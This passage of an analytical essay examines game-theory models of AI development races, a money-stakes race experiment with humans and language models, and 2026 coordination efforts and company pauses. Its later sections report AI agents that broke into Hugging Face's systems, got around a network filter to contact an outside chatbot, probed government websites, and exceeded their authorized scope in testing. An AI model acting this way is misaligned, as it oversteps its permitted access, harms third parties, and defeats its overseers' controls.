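The percentages in the table are illustrations. Gan took the 75% risk and the length of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. Because Gan chose that strength, the model can't be evidence that the contest is strong, but it is better evidence about the direction of the effects. When being first matters half as much for winning the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. With two laboratories instead of three, the risk is 53%, and with four it is 81%. The common rule serves the laboratories' owners and gives no weight to the public, who might prefer an even lower risk or might want the benefits of AI sooner.

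Gan's results also qualify the idea that sharing information is dangerous. In the model, if all the laboratories published their research immediately, none could get ahead, because each one's work would advance the others as much as itself. They would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. Publishing research closes the gap between laboratories, whereas revealing how capable a laboratory is only lets rivals see the gap. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, that laboratories keep some findings private, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals who would read what is published.

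### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a close race isn't always dangerous, although it is in the models so far. In its model, two states compete over a new military technology. In each period, a state can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. If it uses the technology now, it can choose a powerful version or a weaker but safer one. A state that is behind may catch up in time, or it may gamble with a version it barely understands.

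As a simplified example of when the gamble makes sense, suppose the laggard will certainly lose the race if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would lower its payoff by 100, and some chance of winning. Otherwise it loses as before.

| Laggard's situation | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Losing costs 60, and rushing wins 30% of the time | 60 | 50 |
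| Losing costs 60, and rushing wins 5% of the time | 60 | 65 |
| Losing costs 30, and rushing wins 30% of the time | 30 | 35 |

Only the first laggard rushes. The second is too weak for rushing to be worth the risk, and the third doesn't mind losing enough to take that risk. If the first laggard caught up, the race would become safer, because the laggard would have a fair chance of winning without rushing and would understand the technology well enough to match its earlier performance at a lower risk. The other two would make the race more dangerous by catching up, since they stay out of it while they are behind and start taking risks once they draw level.

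A dangerous laggard can also push the leader to take more risk. Since a disaster would harm both states, the leader may use a risky version of its AI to end the race before the laggard causes one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a related problem with monitoring. Reliable inspections can calm a race while both sides are far from finishing, but near the end the laggard may learn from them that it is about to lose and make a last, reckless attempt to win.

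*Racing to the Precipice* has no such laggards under public information, because the most capable team always wins and the others know it. Which account is more realistic depends on whether a developer that is behind can win by taking a chance. That seems possible in AI, where nobody knows which line of research will work. Stafford and colleagues are cautious about drawing policy from their result. A third country might conclude that it should help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get too far ahead to be caught. They think that reducing the enmity between the two may work better, and in their model doing so never increases the risk. They also assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so a real race could be more dangerous than the one they model.

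In the same model, a technical fix can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can choose between two versions of a weapon. The safer version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of winning, and the powerful version has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a 45% chance of winning. Otherwise the state is defeated. If a disaster is a loss of 100 and a defeat is a loss of 60, the expected losses are 44 for the safer version and 45 for the powerful one, so the state uses the safer version. Engineers then reduce the powerful version's chance of disaster to 20% without making it any more likely to win. Its expected loss falls to 41, so the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. Economists call this risk compensation. The engineers would have to get the powerful version's risk below 5% to make the world safer than it was when they started.

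Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major military powers have been reluctant to use weapons that choose their targets without a human, partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might change their minds while much of the danger remained. Gan finds a milder version of the effect among AI laboratories. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the laboratories speed up, so the risk falls only from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if they kept to the same pace.

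Safety research still helps in Gan's case, but in the weapons case, whether it helps depends on what the rivals are already doing. If the state's loss from defeat were 90 instead of 60, it would use the powerful version from the start, and the engineers' work would simply cut the risk from 30% to 20%.

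## When competitors hold back

In the two-developer game, both developers work fast when each would lose 100 in a disaster. Suppose the loss, *L*, is 200 instead and nothing else changes. If both are careful, each still expects 50. If only one works fast, it expects 80 − 40 = 40 and its careful rival expects −40. If both work fast, each expects 40 − 40 = 0. The table shows Developer A's results.

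| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50 | −40 |
| **A is fast** | 40 | 0 |

Developer A now does better by being careful if B is careful, and by being fast if B is fast. The same is true for B, so mutual care and mutual speed are both Nash equilibria. Both developers prefer mutual care, but either may choose speed if it doesn't trust the other to be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt.

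If A thinks the probability that B will be careful is *p*, A expects 90*p* − 40 from being careful and 40*p* from being fast, so it should be careful only if *p* is above 80%. For any loss *L* above 150, the required probability is 40 / (0.2*L* + 10), which falls to 44% when *L* is 400 and to 19% when *L* is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore makes care easier to sustain, as long as the rival's choice is still open.

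A promise from B is weak evidence, because B benefits from A's caution even if B plans to be fast. An inspector's report can be stronger evidence. Suppose A is 60% confident that B will be careful, and an inspector always clears a careful developer but catches a fast one only half the time. A clean report raises A's confidence to 75%, which is still too low for A to choose caution. If the inspector catches 70% of fast developers, a clean report raises it to 83%, which is high enough.

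If *L* is 100, an inspector would not help, because A gains 10 by being fast even when it is certain that B is careful. Somebody would have to change the payoffs. A fine of 20 for being fast would turn that game into a trust game too, and a fine above 40 would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Pacing without a contract

Real developers watch each other for years and can change speed as they go. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without a contract or a government to make them.

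In their model, each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. When it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and end both companies' profits for good. The yearly risk of disaster, or hazard, rises or stays the same as the distance above the threshold grows. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both profit when they advance together.

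Suppose the two companies stand level on the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh convert the hazard of the race into an "effective hazard" λ, the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth the same. Pacing can last only if

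λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Companies will hold back only if the risk from racing is at least as large as the extra profit growth from it. Profits from a joint race are the right comparison because a company that breaks away alone sets the frontier itself. It runs the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. So if a joint race is worth more than pacing, each company will break away.

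A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses growth at the full rate of (1 − *g*)α, since its restraint doesn't slow the rival. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium as long as λ is no higher than (1 − *g*)α. This limit is above the minimum λ for pacing, so there is a range of hazards in which either racing or pacing can happen. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.3 for β.

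| Effective hazard per year | Safety advances at 0.6 | Safety advances at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Only racing | Only racing |
| 6% | Only racing | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
| 25% | Only pacing | Only pacing |

Where both are possible, the companies face the trust problem again. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level, but the rival never stops racing. The first company ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make a purely profit-seeking company race.

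In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favors pacing, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that a safety improvement can tempt a state to use a more dangerous weapon. The results differ because safety progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model also lets companies advance faster without danger, so they give up less by not racing. Patience also favors pacing if the hazard keeps rising during a race, because patient companies care more about the dangerous later years.

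Companies can use a threat to keep each other from racing. Each holds back as long as the other always has, and races forever once the other breaks away. This threat changes the prisoner's dilemma with *L* at 100. A company that speeds up hopes to get 60 instead of 50 at first, but it gets only 20 once its rival speeds up too. Such threats fail when the hazard is too low, because the companies would then rather both race than both hold back.

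The companies may also start too late. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, they would race even under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, because safety would take a long time to catch up and they would face the danger throughout the wait.

All this assumes that both companies can see the threshold and agree on the hazard. Nobody can measure either for real AI, and a company that puts the hazard at 6% would behave differently from a rival that puts it at 15%. The model also assumes, pessimistically, that companies ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if companies take some of that harm into account.

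### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens when a rival sees a company's progress only after a fixed delay. During that delay, a company can secretly move faster than the shared pace. If safety advances at 0.6 of full speed and the delay is six months, the company gains a lead worth about ten weeks of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing, but it can't close the gap.

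The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. The table applies their formula to the same invented values of α and β, with safety advancing at 0.6, profits discounted at 25% a year and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 9% | About 8 months |
| 10% | About 16 months |
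| 15% | About 5½ years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could make cheating less attractive by letting outside evaluators track their internal research, because rivals would then respond to cheating sooner.

This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing a rival's capability often makes a race more dangerous. The teams in that model choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to judge how close the contest is. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep responding to each other, so they can also use it to punish a rival that cheats.

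### Two states that consider a pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar range of results for two states that compete to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly all economically useful thinking. In their model, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by accepting a 15% risk of a shared catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win later, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban, under which nobody would win.

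The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, as in the two-developer game when *L* is 200. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all contest. The left-hand column gives the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

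| Cost of catastrophe | Equal states | Frontrunner with an 88% chance at equal caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 6 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 12 | Both pause | Both pause |

For equal states, a mutual pause becomes possible at a cost of 1.6 and becomes the only outcome at 8.9. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, these figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9. They fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are twice as uncertain that greater capability will bring victory, because cutting corners then gains them less.

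Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The surveys didn't cover how much danger a race would add to careful development, so the figure is an assumption with some support. Lowering it to 5% has mixed effects. A mutual pause would then need a cost of at least 2.9, but racing would stop being stable at 5.2. This is because, in the model, a less reckless race is also slower, so racing alone brings less of an advantage.

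The preprint argues that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Its evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government considers the harm of a catastrophe several times greater than the benefit of winning the race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

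### Whether winning would be decisive

The case for racing is strongest if the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate all others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this case before arguing against it. If AGI is close and an authoritarian government is trying to build it, a state that holds back risks its independence. Delay would make people wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, and it may do little for safety, because researchers learn to control powerful AI partly by studying it and using it in their work. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead may also quickly become a very large one.

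The case for racing is even stronger if the rival is certain to race, because racing would then add little danger and might save the first state from being dominated.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A state with the thirtieth generation of a technology might dominate a rival with the fifteenth, but perhaps not one with the twenty-ninth. A long lead is hard to keep because rivals can copy methods, learn from a model's outputs or steal the model itself. A government that expected to be dominated might also sabotage the leader's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could speed up AI research, but argue that very fast progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

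Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument in payoffs. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They reduce the payoff of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and that of racing alone to 3 because victory may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But these payoffs give only weak support for restraint. Racing is now as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and remains better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. The payoff of racing alone would have to be less than 3 to produce a real trust game.

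Much therefore depends on their further claim that a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, while a state that holds back can use agreements to make restraint more attractive. They argued in 2025 that no real AGI race was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were giving many models away. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Supporters of racing who believe China is certain to race may therefore accept most of the argument and still disagree with its conclusion.

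Agreements need verification, which shows whether the other side is complying, and usually enforcement, which penalizes cheating. Inspectors could count advanced chips and check what they compute, though this would become less reliable if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. States could also use deterrence, threatening to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. This would make racing while others hold back less attractive, but a state that wrongly suspected a secret project might bomb a data center and start a war.

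### Attempts at coordination in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a pause. They reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

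The letter stated an intention, whose value depends on which game the companies are playing. Axios calls it a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that is right, signatures make no difference, because each company would still gain by speeding up while the others slowed down. In a trust game, it helps a little if a company knows that senior people at its rivals are also worried. The tools requested in the letter could help much more, but they take time to build. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi defends the letter for this reason, arguing that companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down will be unable to coordinate or will have to use worse methods.

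Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

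Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. But Fudenberg and Koh's mechanism would work only if rivals also learned how capable the company's unreleased models are and believed the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A competitor might reasonably question how frank Accenture will be about such a large customer.

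OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, so the two companies could in principle learn about each other. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of the withheld models, but rivals would take longer to see a company's progress, which makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly observes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

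Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. Each reaction gave the other side reason to doubt that its rival would be careful.

Later that month, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditors could supply information if they publish their findings. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty, so the accord hardly changes the payoffs.

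Reuters reported the same month that the United States and China had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other is advancing. The agreement on dialogue is so far only a stated intention to keep talking.

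In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei welcomed the channel but wanted the United States to keep its export restrictions on China, which help preserve the American lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to pause, but depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, it can also push the laggard to race.

The November essay also reports that evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and it outlines American legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI systems. Of these initiatives, only such a law would change the payoffs substantially, because it would penalize a company that raced ahead and assure the others that their rivals faced the same penalty. It would bind only companies within American jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests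 that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

### Incumbents and competition law

An agreement to slow down may benefit the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The American Conservative objects that audits and other requirements would create a cartel, because only rich companies could afford to comply.

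How far this is true depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models applies first to the leader and leaves smaller companies free to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader on the threshold slows down while the follower races until they are level. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose this. But an expensive audit that every developer must pass burdens a small company more than a large one. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and some proposals apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt such exemptions will spare them the cost of compliance.

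Even a limit that treats newcomers fairly could be wrong for the public if the companies set it themselves, because it would serve their owners, as the joint-profit rule does in Gan's model. This is a good argument for having a government set the limit, but a weaker one for letting the race continue.

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers usually suffer, and an agreement to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. It would also cover companies that refused to cooperate.

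Without such a law, a company can still slow down on its own and speed up again if its rivals don't follow. Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium requires only this, and separate decisions are generally harder to challenge than a signed agreement. However, the companies would have to see each other's internal progress, and competition authorities can also object when rivals exchange sensitive information. An independent evaluator who published only a general measure of each company's capabilities might reduce that risk, but rivals would know less about whether anyone was cheating.

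## What experiments and company conduct show about racing

The race models predict what developers would do if they understood their payoffs and responded sensibly. Only experiments and companies' past conduct under pressure can show whether people and companies behave this way.

### A race game played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had each run an imaginary technology company. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

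In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

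Unsafe choices put only winners, including tied winners, at risk of a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had been unsafe in half the rounds had half that chance.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gambles barely predicted how they played.

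The rules of the game help explain the first failure. The table shows what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never unsafe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe every time | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe move is enough to win the prize, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A higher maximum risk therefore penalizes constant unsafe play but hardly reduces the incentive to get half a step ahead. A rival who stays safe ends up with about 9 points instead of 59, and so has a strong reason to respond with an unsafe move.

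Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and its members chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time. But the three groups took part on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups isn't statistically significant in a model that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

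### What the players reacted to

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than results that researchers predicted in advance.

The strongest pattern was that players who had just played safe were more likely to choose unsafe development next if their rival had just been unsafe. This effect would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a type of model that allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that type of model, the effect would raise a 50% chance to only 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from some pairs being more aggressive throughout.

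The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This result is barely significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates instead suggest that leaders are slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the player's own tendency to be unsafe, because unsafe moves put a player ahead and people who are often unsafe therefore tend to be leaders.

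Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. A person playing alone might also have chosen unsafe development more than half the time, since it paid more in every round. And fear of losing may not be why people copy a rival's unsafe move. They may want to retaliate, or they may take the move as a sign that unsafe play is normal.

A setback also harmed only the winner, who lost money, whereas the disaster in the two-developer game was shared. Players could hurt each other only by competing. If a setback had hurt a bystander, participants might have been more careful out of concern for that person, or less careful because someone else would have borne the harm. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit and that the race was short and simple compared with real ones.

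### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared their play with that of the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han both worked on this study. The table covers the humans and six of the models. The last column gives the factor that best predicted a player's unsafe choices after the first round.

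| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but hardly reacted to its rival, so a model can come close to that average while playing differently from humans. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and on almost none when it was high, a sharper switch than humans ever made. Fernández Domingos and Han had also modeled a population whose members copy the most successful strategies. Pham and colleagues report that, with its standard settings, this model predicts unsafe play 99%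 of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. It comes close to the human results only if imitation is weak and people often change strategy at random, so it explains rather little about why they played as they did.

The results are evidence against the claim that whoever replaced an actor would face the same pressures and do much the same. All players faced the same rules, yet they ranged from 17% to 83%, and individual humans also covered almost the whole range. Behavior evidently depended a lot on the player as well as the incentives. Competition could still favor unsafe players, because human winners had chosen unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. If careful companies lose and close, an industry can become less careful without any company changing its behavior.

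The models' choices may reveal little about strategy. A sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as fond of risk, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, while the humans' own taste for risk had almost no connection with their play. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but only with a small one outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but until somebody tests them, a low rate of unsafe play could simply mean that a model tends to pick the option called "safe".

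Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. As the number of players grew, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* more teams usually mean more danger. But these races are a poor test of that theory because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

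### Anthropic's pledge to pause

At least one AI company has named competition as a reason for weakening a safety promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that matched dangerous capabilities with the protections they would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to temporarily stop training more powerful models if Anthropic could no longer keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026.

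The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also contains industry-wide recommendations and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to press coverage at the time, including Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

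Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, identifies a collective-action problem as the company's main justification. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This corresponds to the right-hand column of the two-developer game, where the rival is already fast.

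The change was less abrupt than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, says that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly allowed for this if other developers didn't make similar commitments. If so, the original pledge was partly conditional, like the restraint of Fudenberg and Koh's companies.

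The revision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders regard rivals as a reason to promise less, but weaker evidence that rivals caused the change. A company that dropped a promise to earn more revenue would also prefer to blame its competitors, because that explanation is more flattering. The old rule, which Semafor describes as a binary trigger, may also have been too crude, and a company might want to replace such a rule even if it had no rivals. The change in written policy also doesn't show that Anthropic has released any particular model with less testing. The company restricted access to Claude Mythos two months later, so it was still exercising caution after dropping the pledge.

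The revision can still affect other developers if their caution depends on trusting Anthropic to be careful. An unconditional pledge would justify that trust if they believed it. Making the pledge conditional or rewriting the policy often gives them less reason for trust. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy in April and May 2026.

### Pauses and delays at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI slowed some of its training in 2026, which contradicts the simplest account of racing, that no company slows down unless its rivals do. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

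In September OpenAI went further and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools such as internet access. Accounts of the reason differ. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, pointed to an agent that had got around a network filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

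Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI gave up time on each occasion without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. But a company could do this without much concern for the public. A model that breaks into other companies' computers can bring its developer lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the developer bears a good part of the harm itself. The race models predict that competition will make companies less careful, not that they will ignore such harm to themselves.

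The length of a pause matters as much as whether it happened. Suppose proper repairs would take eight weeks, but the company resumes after two because a rival is about to launch. Outsiders would see a voluntary pause, although competition had cut it by three-quarters. We can't tell from OpenAI's statements how long it would have waited without competitors. The pauses also followed incidents, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI responds to a visible failure than of how much it tests beforehand. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about testing, because the company acted on its own test results before the public had the model.

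The evidence on Meta is thinner. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay of a Muse model while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The example suited his argument because it implied that companies can be trusted to decide for themselves. Safety concerns may well have been the reason for the delay, but companies also delay products that perform badly or aren't finished, and his remark isn't enough to rule this out.

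### Whether AI races are like earlier ones

Companies have cut safety to compete for well over a century, and governments have often stopped them. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation as examples. It attributes these races to externalities, since the harm from poor safety fell on customers and workers, who found it hard to judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of that harm. Governments can do this with inspections, liability or labels that give customers better information.

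Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ by sector, and their most encouraging case is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, though four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are a small sample. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber's fatal crash as an example of competitive pressure. The two accounts are compatible because pressure can lead a company to take risks that the market and regulators later punish, in this case after someone had died.

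Narayanan and Kapoor's discouraging case is social media. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds do, whereas people can usually trace a car crash to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

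They also doubt that countries will race to adopt unsafe AI, because a country that regulates badly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which caused no arms race even though nuclear weapons did. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

Frontier development is a hard case for this argument, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor say they worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications. The distinction works for a hospital tool, which can't hurt patients until a hospital uses it, but less well for a model that can act on the internet during training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer was involved, and a regulator responsible for hospitals or cars would have had no authority over that evaluation.

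The same case supports them in another respect, because investigators could trace the harm to a company, as with a car crash, and the company stopped part of its training. Ordinary liability and regulation might work well for failures like this one. But lawmakers could learn from many smaller disasters in the steamboat and mining industries, and the first major accident with a frontier model might be too large for them to learn this way. The claim that accidents stay local is also weaker for frontier models, since a model running in one country can break into computers in another.

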